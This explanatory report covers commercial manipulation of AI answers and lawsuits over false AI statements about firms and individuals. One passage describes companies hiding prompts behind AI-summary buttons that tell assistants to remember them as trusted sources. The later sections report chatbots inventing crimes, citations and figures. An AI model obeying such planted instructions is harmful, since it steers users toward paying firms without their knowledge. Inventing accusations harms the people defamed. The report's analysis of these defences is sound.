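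The repairs can do harm. PPC Land reports that First Page Sage places a "brand authority statement" about a client on at least ten websites, typically ones that belong to its other clients. For example, several company blogs might call a hot tub maker the "highest-rated for sciatica" so that ChatGPT names it first when users ask about tubs for that condition. An answer engine could mistake these statements for independent opinions, much as it did with the articles about the invented Apollo-9 wristband. Seer Interactive's *Generative Search Optimization*, a guide for marketers, includes a prompt for rewriting content with the instruction, "You may invent these sources but ensure they sound plausible". The prompt adds that the sources mustn't mislead the reader, but invented sources almost inevitably do.

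Some companies try to influence the user's assistant directly instead of through web pages. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, after reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. The companies had put them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. A user who clicked got the summary, but the prompt also contained an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security vendor. Free tools had made the technique easy to copy.

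Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its own Copilot filters out known kinds of malicious prompt, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what it has remembered. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported earlier no longer occurred. The company also advises users to check where such buttons lead and to review their assistant's memory, and it gives security teams ways to search for suspicious links. Microsoft sells both Copilot and security software, so it had reasons to publicise the threat and its defences, but the finding is specific and plausible. A commercial tracker would probably miss such tampering, because the instruction is stored in the assistant's memory for one user and the tracker queries the assistant from its own account.

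### Rivals as a check

The best reply to the problem of flattering errors is that companies could check what AI systems say about their rivals as well as themselves. Marlpit may keep quiet about the false five-year guarantee, but its competitors lose sales because of it, so somebody would have a reason to report each kind of error.

Suppose that 200 of the true answers in the 1,000-answer example praise Marlpit. A rival that disputes everything flattering files 240 complaints, 40 of them about real errors. Marlpit's 100 complaints bring the AI company's total to 340. These cover all 80 errors, but about three in four dispute a true statement. Complaints from a rival can therefore catch the errors that Marlpit leaves out, if somebody with access to the facts sorts the complaints. Otherwise, the AI company might give in to whoever complains most.

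Rivals may also profit more from influencing what chatbots say than from reporting errors. The media relations agency Hard Numbers asked chatbots 50 questions about whether there was any reason not to choose a named provider of business software. Stokel-Walker, in *Companies are getting AI chatbots to smear their competitors*, reports that content from the provider's competitors influenced 70 percent of the answers. For example, OnePageCRM, which sells software for managing customer relationships, had published a review calling its rival folk CRM "too expensive" and "too lean".

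Hard Numbers looked at two other sectors, but the figures aren't comparable because they count sources instead of answers. According to Compare the Cloud's *Competitors are quietly shaping what AI says about your brand*, 70 percent of the sources behind answers about British financial technology were companies recommending themselves. For firms that store cryptocurrency, six of the top 20 sources (30 percent) were comparisons published by one of the brands being compared. Hard Numbers runs audits for clients, so alarming figures are good for its business. The software question also asked for criticism, which is bound to appear on a competitor's website but is unlikely to appear on the provider's own.

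These figures also don't show that the competitors' claims were false. OnePageCRM told Stokel-Walker that its factual claims came from folk's public documentation and that it stood by them. If that is right, buyers may have learned some unflattering facts from the review that folk would never have published itself. A reader who sees OnePageCRM's logo at the top knows to be sceptical of the review. But Hard Numbers' co-founder, Paul Stollery, told Compare the Cloud that the same content too often seems impartial when a chatbot repeats it.

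Lily Ray, who runs the search consultancy Algorythmic, has seen companies give competitors a good place in their "best of" lists in exchange for the same favour. Seer Interactive's *Want to rank in ChatGPT?* describes many marketing agencies that rank themselves first on their own lists, and some of these agencies also list one another. Seer wasn't sure whether they had coordinated or had let AI write the lists. In either case, a firm that benefits from a rival's flattering list has little reason to report what is wrong with it.

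A competitor's incentive to get an error corrected also depends on who loses sales from it. If Marlpit's false guarantee takes sales equally from nine competitors, the one that gets it corrected pays the whole cost but recovers only a ninth of the lost sales, so each may wait for another to act. If an answer engine says that electric bicycle batteries never catch fire, the error benefits the whole trade, and no manufacturer has a reason to object.

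### Filling gaps with true information

Defenders of GEO also reply that honest firms use it to supply facts that answer engines lack. There is good evidence that some do. Stacy Simpson, marketing chief of the healthcare software company Athenahealth, found in late 2024 that chatbots didn't know about some of the company's products and relied on websites that were years out of date. Griffith, in *Why AI chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo*, reports that the company cleaned up its old pages and published 250,000 words of new material in six months. The same article describes Evertune, whose clients look for chatbot answers that are wrong, outdated or missing context. It also describes carmakers that have put their entire owner's manuals online, which probably helps chatbots answer drivers' questions correctly.

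But Athenahealth reported that chatbots were more likely to cite it, which doesn't show that their answers had become more accurate. Wen and colleagues point out that honest and dishonest firms both want to appear in more answers, and differ only in whether they keep to true and verifiable content.

Honest GEO also leaves out whatever the client would prefer people not to know. Marlpit could publish 250,000 accurate words about its bicycles without mentioning the recall, and an engine that read only some of the pages would be less likely to find the recall. Aleyda Solis, who founded the marketing agency Orainti, complained that the Wall Street Journal hadn't distinguished brands that deserve to appear in an answer from those that don't. The distinction is fair, but the agency that decides whether a brand deserves to appear usually works for that brand.

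A complete ban on promotional content could still do harm. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a game-theory model by Chenxi Liao and two colleagues. In the model, a firm sells either a good or a poor product and can add "synthetic content", meaning favourable mentions it writes to influence AI systems. The AI recommends a product once it finds enough favourable content. Consumers then investigate for themselves and think less of any product whose synthetic content they detect.

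If the poor products are very bad, allowing synthetic content hurts consumers, and a good firm caught using it looks like a bad one. If the poor products are only mediocre, synthetic content can help good but little-known firms get noticed, so a ban may backfire. This gives some support for letting a firm like Marlpit promote itself, but the argument relies on consumers checking elsewhere before they buy. It also doesn't excuse fabricated claims, which Liao treats as deceit.

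### Labels for commercial influence

Another approach is to tell users when somebody has paid for the material behind an answer. Publishers already sell this kind of influence. Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026) reports that the start-up Stacker distributes sponsored content from DoorDash, Unilever and other brands to thousands of publishers, and quotes its chief executive on how such mentions raise AI visibility. *Marketing to the machines* (Purcell, 2026), an opinion piece citing the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that Axios itself and Time have begun to market their prominence in AI answers to advertisers. Time's chief operating officer described a data product that would never appear on the web and was "just marketing to the bots". A label on a sponsored article can warn people who visit the page, but it would not work for Time's product because nobody would see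 it.

Wen and colleagues, who presented their paper at a machine-learning conference in 2026, want the label in the answer itself. It would appear when any page the engine used or cited for a key claim came from a source with a commercial tie. To avoid false alarms, only clear signals would trigger it, such as affiliate links, code that marks a page as sponsored, or structured data on who funded it. Platforms would test the wording on users and add a note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong. Wen and colleagues also ask regulators to extend American rules on undisclosed advertising to AI answers, and platforms to show why they chose their sources and what else they could have used.

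For that last request, the paper includes a small test of how easily sources change. When the researchers slightly reworded 30 questions, all three Gemini models cited a different set of websites for every question. But the paper doesn't report what happened when a model got the same wording twice. Answer engines often change their answers anyway, so the rewording may have caused only part of the difference.

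One objection the paper considers is that labels make people distrust accurate content. The paper answers that unreliable labels are a reason to use few of them, not to leave commercial influence hidden. It has a stronger answer to the objection that better filters will solve the problem. Filters screen for false or malicious material, but much commercial content is accurate and breaks no rule, so a perfect filter would let it through and users still wouldn't know who had paid for it.

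A greater difficulty is that the clear signals come mostly from companies that have chosen to disclose. A sponsored article with the proper code would get a label, but First Page Sage's statements on other clients' blogs or a hidden prompt in an assistant's memory might not. If users distrust labelled sources, honest advertisers would be at a disadvantage, and more of them might stop disclosing. Wen and colleagues recognise that hidden promotion already has an advantage, and they propose that platforms demote or exclude sources that conceal it, but platforms would have to find those sources first. Microsoft found its 31 companies by searching links in email traffic, which few outside auditors could do.

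## Businesses that went to court over false AI answers

A company that finds a harmful error in an AI answer can publish a correction or complain to the AI company, and sue if neither works. By November 2025, plaintiffs in the United States had filed at least six defamation cases over AI-generated content, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprinted New York Times article. Several legal experts told the Times that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, had a particularly strong case.

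### How Wolf River found out

In late 2024, Wolf River's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. When they asked the former customers why, the customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. Executives searched for the company themselves and found the claim in AI-written text at the top of the results. The search box also suggested phrases about a settlement.

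Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the court file that contains its complaint, gives an earlier date: employees found the false statements around 2 September 2024. It does not say what led them to look. Both accounts could be true if staff saw the text in September and managers understood its effect only when customers began to leave. Neither account mentions a tracker. PPC Land notes that Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, so if the September date is right, the text had probably been up for less than four months when employees found it.

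Wolf River heard about the false answers from customers partly because it sells solar systems, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. People spending that much look up the installer, and if one cancels a signed contract, a salesperson can ask why. A diner who reads something false about a restaurant eats elsewhere without telling the owner why.

### A lawsuit assembled from other companies' lawsuits

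One AI answer stated that Wolf River was facing a lawsuit for misleading customers about savings, pressuring them and hiding fees. It attributed this to "recent news reports" and cited four pages:

- a Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees in solar sales
- a review of Wolf River on Angie's List, where homeowners rate contractors
- an April 2022 notice from the attorney general about a lawsuit involving ten other parties
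- a KROC News article about the same lawsuit.

Wolf River Electric says that none of these pages reports a lawsuit against it and that the last two never mention it. According to the complaint, the details changed with the search.

| Search | What the AI answer claimed |
|---|---|
| wolf river electric lawsuit | The state was suing Wolf River now or, in another version, had sued it in 2022 |
| wolf river electric lawsuit minnesota settlement | The state had sued Wolf River as a solar lender, and its cases had returned over $300,000 to consumers |
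| wolf river electric lawsuit update today | The state had sued by April 2022 and the case was still open |
| wolf river electric sued by attorney general | The state had sued Wolf River as a solar lender in March 2024 |

The attorney general did sue solar sales companies in 2022 and four solar lenders in 2024. Google's AI seems to have added Wolf River, which doesn't lend money, to both cases. Someone who ran all four searches might have noticed that the date kept changing, but a customer would probably run only one.

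This error is hard for a reputation firm to fix because, on Wolf River's account, the notice and the KROC article were accurate reports about other companies and contained nothing to correct. A typical tracker might also have missed the error, because every search in the table names the company and asks about a lawsuit. Ranqo, for example, leaves the brand's name out of its prompts by default. Customers had a reason to ask about a lawsuit because Google suggested those phrases when they typed the company's name. Google says its suggestions reflect real searches, so worried customers may have caused it to suggest the same searches to others.

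The claim also spread beyond the AI answers. On 27 February 2025, a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River over hidden fees. By 5 March, Google's ordinary results for one of these searches included the Reddit discussion. Wolf River says the user had relied on Google, though it hasn't proved this. If the user did, Google's error had been repeated on a web page that Google's AI could retrieve as a source. Some AI answers also advised readers to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers had done so.

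### The claim for damages and Google's defence

Wolf River's complaint, dated 11 March 2025, describes four lost sales from that month. Two customers cancelled contracts worth $39,680 and $150,000, a non-profit dropped projects worth $174,044, and a prospective customer turned down a $26,400 proposal. The four total about $390,000, close to the $388,000 in terminated contracts that The Star reports.

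The company claims far more. A letter delivered with the complaint put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million, and by June it estimated the total at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The four sales come to less than 2 percent of the $24.7 million, and they took place in 2025, so they don't document any of the loss claimed for 2024. They are good evidence that some customers believed the false answers, but supporting the larger sums requires estimating how many others did and how many would have bought otherwise.

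Google denied liability in April 2025. It argued that the claims were barred by the First Amendment and by Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. It also argued that Wolf River had failed to limit its own losses. *Defamation by chatbot*, an article by lawyers in the Daily Journal, contends that Section 230 doesn't protect generative AI. Wolf River's case fits that argument well, because the company says that none of the sites Google cited had made the AI's claim.

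Google told the New York Times that it "acted quickly to fix" the problem as soon as it found out. But Wolf River had already tried Google's correction tools without success. In November 2025, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the false claim. That was eight months after Wolf River sued and fourteen months after it discovered the error, according to its complaint.

The courts have also been slow. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, and Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state court on 9 January 2026. Google had 30 days to request the move after receiving the $24.7 million letter in March, but took almost three months. By the time of the January order, the parties had spent ten months without a ruling on whether Google was responsible for the answers. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) still listed the case as pending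 in late August, and the January order is the latest known ruling.

The early American cases have mostly gone badly for plaintiffs. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's review, warns that businesses may have limited recourse. Wolf River is in a better position than most because it can name customers who acted on the false answers, and because it is probably not a public figure, so it would have to prove only that Google was negligent. Ryan and colleagues also say that how a company responds when told of an error now matters in such cases. That could help Wolf River if it can show when Google learned of the error. A man suing Google in Illinois likewise alleges that it kept repeating falsehoods after he complained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

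### The Munich publishers

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, case 26 O 869/26) ordered Google to stop making certain false claims about two local publishers. Google's AI Overviews had tied them to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with companies that did have dubious practices. One answer began, "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices," according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). None of the pages Google linked to connected the publishers with those companies.

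The publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop earlier in the year, but Google didn't correct the answers, according to ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). The publishers then obtained an interim injunction, a temporary court order made before a full trial. Among other things, it forbids claims about scams, subscription traps, links to the dubious companies and phone calls that never took place.

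The case depended on the difference between direct and indirect liability. Somebody who pins a card with a false accusation to a café's noticeboard is directly liable for it, because the statement is theirs. The café's owner is only indirectly liable. He has to act once someone points out a card that is clearly unlawful, but he doesn't have to check every card beforehand. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German courts had treated search engines like the café's owner, because the internet would be unusable if search engines had to monitor everything they list.

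The Munich court treated Google as the author of the AI Overview. It reasoned that AI Overviews present information in their own words and structure, and that this one contained claims found in none of its sources. Google alone controls the system, and only Google can compare each answer with its sources. The publishers could check answers about themselves, but only after Google had shown them to users. The court also found that the reason for treating search engines more leniently didn't apply, since people can use the web without AI Overviews.

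Google argued that users could follow the links and check the answer. The court replied that the answer was complete and understandable without the links. It compared the answer to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if nobody reads the full article. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone considered them unreliable.

The court's most persuasive argument was that indirect liability could leave the publishers without a remedy. They couldn't sue the linked websites, which hadn't made the false claims. If Google had to answer only for obvious violations, it might escape liability too, because a publisher's letter denying a connection to another company doesn't make the falsehood obvious. The publishers' evidence included sworn statements that they had no such connection.

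This argument is weaker when the source itself is false. Someone harmed by a planted page could in principle sue whoever wrote it. An AI answer that repeats the page still puts the claim in its own words, so Google might also be directly liable, but the court in the Munich case didn't need to decide that.

Google maintains that AI Overviews reflect what is already on the web and can misread it, as ordinary search results can. It announced an appeal on 12 June (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters).

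### Other German rulings

Three other German courts have supported liability for AI answers, on different legal grounds. In September 2025, the regional court in Frankfurt (2-06 O 271/25) accepted such liability in principle under competition law. Later that month, Hamburg's regional court (324 O 461/25) applied personality rights, which protect reputation among other things, to a chatbot's invented claim. On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm (4 UKl 3/25) based a similar duty on the law against unfair competition and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

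Vetrugno's conclusion that German courts are converging on the same answer seems premature, because a Berlin court ruled the other way in June 2026. The Federal Court of Justice could clarify the law by deciding the Hamm appeal, but a decision under unfair-competition law might not settle what a misdescribed company can demand for damage to its reputation.

### What liability does to the incentive to monitor

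If an AI company is liable only after notice, it has little legal reason to look for errors itself. It may even prefer not to look, in case finding a false statement counts as knowing about it. Outside audits can then lead to that notice. If an audit found that an engine's answers included a false claim that Marlpit, the made-up bicycle firm, had gone bankrupt, Marlpit could notify the company that runs the engine, which could be liable from then on.

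A good notice needs the exact question, the full answer, the date, the cited pages and proof of the correct facts, so a visibility score wouldn't be much use. Wolf River's court file contains much of this, including printouts of searches with their web addresses and times. A tracker that stores complete answers could produce the same record automatically, but somebody at the client would still have to send it. Ignoring the alerts could also weaken a later lawsuit. Google already argues that Wolf River failed to limit its losses, and that argument would be stronger against a company that had ignored months of alerts.

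Direct liability gives an AI company a reason to check its answers before anyone complains. That reason is stronger when more of the affected businesses find the errors and sue. Suppose an AI system makes harmful false statements about 1,000 businesses, and each lawsuit would cost its operator €50,000. If one business in 100 notices and sues, the total cost is €500,000. If audits raise that to one in ten, the cost is €5 million. A checking system that cost €2 million and prevented all the errors would pay for itself only in the second case. Outside audits therefore still matter under direct liability, because without them an AI company may face too few lawsuits to make checking worth the money.

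The check that the Munich court had in mind, comparing each answer with its sources, would probably have caught both the Munich and the Wolf River errors, but it would also flag many true statements. An analysis by the start-up Oumi, cited by The Decoder, found that 91 percent of AI Overviews were correct, but that the linked pages didn't support 56 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, about 51 of every 100 answers would be correct but unsupported, and nine would be wrong. If Google withheld every unsupported answer, it would lose at least five true answers for each false one it stopped. These rates come from a general test, not from questions about businesses. Google could also limit the check to serious accusations, where mistakes do the most harm.

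Google could also reduce its risk by saying less. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that answer engines will stop naming businesses that they could easily confuse with others. This is Manic's opinion, but the incentive exists. When Seer Interactive tested answers about itself, Claude gave the fewest wrong answers per prompt, largely because it so often gave no answer. A small firm with a common name might escape false accusations only if answer engines stop mentioning it, and it can't easily sue over being left out.

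Liability also does little about flattering errors, since Marlpit won't sue over an answer that overstates its guarantee. The competition-law rulings could help, because German law lets competitors and some associations sue over unfair practices. A rival might therefore be able to challenge a flattering answer, though it would have to pay for the lawsuit alone.

### What a court order corrects

The false texts had stopped appearing by the time the Munich court ruled, but the court still issued the injunction because nothing prevented the system from producing them again and Google hadn't given a binding promise backed by a penalty. This was sensible, given how much AI answers vary.

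Even so, the order protects only the two publishers. Google could probably comply by blocking any answer that links their names to fraud, without changing how its system tells companies apart. Another publisher that the system confused with the same dubious firms would have to start again with its own letter. An AI company is more likely to fix how its system tells companies apart if it faces many such orders, or if damages make correcting individual answers more expensive than fixing the system.

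A narrow fix can fail even for the company that won it. The false claim that Wolf River was being sued appeared under several search phrases, with different dates and accusations, so blocking one answer would have left the others. According to the amended complaint, AI answers also falsely named four of its executives as defendants. A filter that looked only for the company's name could miss an answer about its finance chief, Jonathan Latcham. An order against Google would not change ChatGPT's answers, remove the Reddit post, or reach customers who had already read the claim and chosen another installer.

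How far a court order reaches across borders is also uncertain. Vetrugno reports that the Munich court relied on European jurisdiction rules when it refused to limit its injunction to Germany. A judge elsewhere might not enforce it, particularly in the United States, where Google claims constitutional protection for the same kind of answer.

### Who can afford to sue

Wolf River is Minnesota's largest solar contractor and has 200 employees, according to Haynes Boone. Its general counsel signed the original complaint. Few small businesses have a lawyer on staff, and most would struggle to pay one through ten months of argument over which court should hear the case. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers even if it wins, so a shop that lost $20,000 in sales might spend far more than that to recover it.

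The Munich case was quicker and cheaper for the plaintiffs. Google has to pay 80 percent of the legal costs, and each publisher has to pay 10 percent because the court rejected two minor requests. But a business that sues risks paying most of the costs if it loses, and it can't be sure which view its local court will take.

Settlements could limit what other businesses gain from these lawsuits. Nina Brown, a media-law professor at Syracuse University, told the New York Times that she expected AI companies to settle any case they might lose, to avoid a verdict that would encourage other plaintiffs. A settlement could compensate Wolf River, but it would set no precedent for a smaller installer whose customers stopped calling without saying why.

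## False AI answers about individuals

The customers who cancelled their contracts with Wolf River could tell the company why. An individual rarely gets that kind of warning. A landlord who reads in an AI answer that an applicant has a criminal record can choose another tenant without telling the applicant why.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, found out how ChatGPT described him by asking it. Robby Starbuck, an American activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, says he spent almost two years telling Google that its AI was generating false stories about him.

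### A murder that never happened

According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family home in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder the third. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town as Trondheim and said he had three sons. The age gap between the two supposed victims was also close to the real one.

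Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. On 20 March 2025, noyb, a non-profit in Vienna that campaigns for data protection rights, filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet.

An American defamation suit would have been difficult. JD Harriman, a lawyer quoted in Smith's *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI* (2025), pointed out that ChatGPT had given the answer only to Holmen. If Holmen forwarded it to somebody else, Harriman argued, Holmen would become the publisher and "would have to sue himself". Data protection law offered another legal option, because noyb reads it as covering false information that a company holds internally as well as what it shares.

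### Correcting a single fact

The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in Norway as well as the EU. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate, and a company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, and Article 15 gives them the right to see what data a company holds on them and where it came from.

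These rights are easy to apply to a customer database, where a clerk can find and correct a wrong birth date. noyb had already tested them on ChatGPT, which kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers involving his name, but that would also block everything else about him.

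OpenAI still makes no firm promise to correct false statements about people. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, says that people can ask for a correction if ChatGPT gets facts about them wrong, and that OpenAI will consider the request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". The policy also tells users not to rely on the accuracy of the models' output. noyb's lawyers reject that as a defence, because warning people that data may be wrong doesn't make it accurate.

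Much depends on what counts as a reasonable step. noyb argues that a system that can't give accurate results about people shouldn't produce information about them at all. Taken literally, that would stop a chatbot from answering questions about anybody, even a prime minister, because no model is right every time. OpenAI's position is too lenient, because it requires less of a company that is less able to correct its errors. A regulator could instead require stronger safeguards for accusations of serious crime than for birthdays.

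It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to delete. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) says that the false data may remain inside the model, and that Holmen can't be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* says that a model generates false information anew rather than copying a mistake from its training data. If so, the model may not store the murder story at all, and OpenAI could argue that it holds no false record to correct. noyb could reply that the accuracy rule must then apply to the answer itself, because the answer is what can ruin someone's reputation.

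Jansen also asks whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data, and suggests that this depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. The statement about Holmen would probably count, because the AI's answer gave his full name, a real city and a month, and nothing in it reads like fiction.

### An answer that others couldn't reproduce

The Decoder asked ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude about Holmen, and none of them repeated the murder story. This is weak evidence against Holmen's account. OpenAI had since changed ChatGPT to search the web when asked about people, and noyb says the false answer stopped after that change. The answer may also have been rare from the start, in which case a few attempts could easily miss it.

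A bigger problem is that noyb published a screenshot of the answer but not the rest of the conversation, in which Holmen had already asked about his brother. A chatbot's reply can draw on everything earlier in the chat, so if Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his sons, that would explain the accurate details. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off and that other accounts produced the same false answer, but it hasn't published evidence of this.

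The regulator can check more easily than the public can, because the complaint includes a link to the conversation, which noyb blacked out in the public version. The context affects how likely other people were to see the story, but not whether the story is false.

noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with Holmen's name, which makes this look like pure invention. Other people have had trouble because of what really is on the web. The Decoder recalls Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot described as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on. James Keene, the man suing Google in Illinois, may have a similar problem. He says he is a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that Google's AI said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women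 and cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, which the Wikipedia article didn't mention. The AI may have mixed him up with the convicted man in his own story.

### From Oslo to Dublin

noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and adjust its model, to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. Under the GDPR a fine can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* notes.

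noyb also tried to keep the case in Norway. When a company operates across Europe, the regulator in the country of its main European office normally takes the lead, and OpenAI has an office in Dublin. noyb argued that this office existed mainly to sell things and that the real decisions about ChatGPT were made in San Francisco. It found only 22 employees on LinkedIn, most of them in sales or customer support. It accused OpenAI of using Dublin to get the "protection by inaction" of the Irish Data Protection Commission.

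The case went to Dublin anyway, and the Irish commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. The last update on noyb's case page came from the commission on that date. In late November 2026, twenty months after noyb filed the complaint, the page still listed it as pending.

Both regulators are short of time, partly because chatbots have made it easier to complain, and complaints now wait in a longer queue. Datatilsynet's annual report says that complaints from individuals rose by 105 percent in 2025 and that people used AI tools to write many of them. These complaints tend to be more complex and can take longer to handle. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission*, reports the same trend in Ireland, where the commissioners have asked people to send "something short and to the point".

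### Starbuck's warnings to Google

Starbuck took his complaint against Google to court. The main account of the case is *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's 24 July opinion refusing to dismiss it. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so all but the last two rows of the timeline below are allegations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck learns that Google's chatbot Bard has linked him to a white supremacist. He posts about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacts him the same day. |
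| 22 February 2024 | He posts again. A senior director who works on Google's AI starts following him. |
| 24 February 2024 | The employee writes that she tried to help but couldn't, and that she has resigned. |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He sends letters that reach Google's legal department. |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI makes the 22 false statements over which he is suing. |
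| 22 October 2025 | He sues Google. |
| 24 July 2026 | Adams denies Google's motion to dismiss. |

The 22 statements include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and an invented shooting. Starbuck's complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), says the AI backed up its claims with nonexistent articles, some attributed to real journalists. Google doesn't argue that any of the 22 statements is true.

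News coverage has been unclear about which AI system the case concerns. Claims Journal describes it as a case about Bard. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Google spokesperson who said most of the allegations concerned Bard's errors, which Google had addressed in 2023. But Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, and all 22 statements date from 2025. The complaint attributes many of them to Gemma, a family of Google models intended mainly for developers. Bard's statements matter only as evidence that Google knew there was a problem.

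In its defence, Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate", according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). His lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, a copy of a Verge report on techyes.pages.dev, quotes Google's phrase "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations".

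The dates give Google's argument some support. Seventeen of the 22 statements come from the two weeks that began on 14 August, just after the second letter, which looks like deliberate testing. At least one question assumed that Starbuck was guilty. Asked how many victims he had, Gemma answered that at least eight women had come forward. Makosiewicz's test of the invented paperweight maker relied on the same kind of question.

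Still, anyone gathering evidence against a chatbot would test it, and a stranger who had heard a rumour about Starbuck might ask a leading question. The right answer was that there were no known victims. The complaint also says that a third party's questions produced some of the false answers, and that two people approached Starbuck in person about things Google's AI had told them. If so, he didn't produce all of the false answers himself.

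### Who read the answers

In defamation law, "publication" means that a statement reached somebody other than the person it describes. A newspaper article obviously does, but a chatbot gives each answer to one user, and usually only that user and the company running the chatbot know about it.

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't said who received the 22 statements. He pointed to his children, his colleagues and the two unnamed people who had approached him. He also alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 different users.

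That number came from the AI, and there is little reason to believe it. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and it can invent an exact figure as easily as a newspaper article. Google objected that Starbuck can't call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its output. His own complaint supports this objection, because it says Bard told him Google had apologised, when Google had not.

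Adams still let Starbuck rely on the figure. Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, and she thought it possible that the AI tracks its users and had counted correctly. She warned that he might later struggle to prove that anybody received the statements. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, call Delaware's rules unusually permissive, so her ruling shows very little about whether he will win. Part of Keene's case has met a somewhat stricter standard. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, and a federal judge let that part go ahead in September 2026.

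Discovery, the next stage of the lawsuit, could produce an actual count of the people who read Google's AI answers about Starbuck. Each side can demand evidence from the other, and Google may have to search its own records for those answers. Commercial trackers can't count the readers because they don't have access to those records.

Google also argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would believe the statements. It relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a radio host lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. That court had evidence about what warnings the reader saw, and it found that a reasonable reader in those circumstances wouldn't have believed ChatGPT's false statement. Adams had no such evidence about Google's warnings and left the question for later. She added that Delaware law doesn't require Starbuck to show that anybody believed the statements.

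Wolf River could count cancelled contracts, but Starbuck's alleged harm is mostly fear. He says he worries that somebody will attack him or his family over crimes he didn't commit, and that police have already arrested one person for threatening to kill him. Adams accepted emotional distress as enough harm for now. Starbuck is asking for $15 million.

### Actual malice and notice

Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure for now, so he has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The US Supreme Court set this standard to protect free debate about prominent people. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that the particular people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice.

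This standard is hard to apply to a chatbot. When a newspaper prints something false, a court can ask what the reporter and editor knew. Nobody at Google reads an AI answer before the user does, so employees can know it is false only if they have learned of the problem some other way. In *Walters*, OpenAI won partly because there was no evidence that anyone there could have known the answer would probably be false.

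Both letters to Google's lawyers arrived before the first of the 22 statements. Adams wrote that the letters might have identified the same false claims and reached the people who could act on them, and that those people might then have done nothing. Starbuck could use such inaction as evidence of actual malice. The posts on X are weaker evidence because they concerned an older product and statements he isn't suing over, but Adams didn't rule them out.

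This argument has a gap because neither letter is in the court record, so Adams didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned. The accusations also kept changing. The false claim that Starbuck joined the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 appears four times on the list, between 15 and 27 August. If a letter had warned Google about that claim, those four statements would be his best evidence. The invented shooting appears once, in October, and a letter from August could hardly have mentioned it if the AI hadn't yet generated it. Starbuck would then have to argue that Google was reckless because it knew its AI generated false accusations of crimes against him, even if it didn't know which crime would come next. Adams didn't have to decide whether that is enough.

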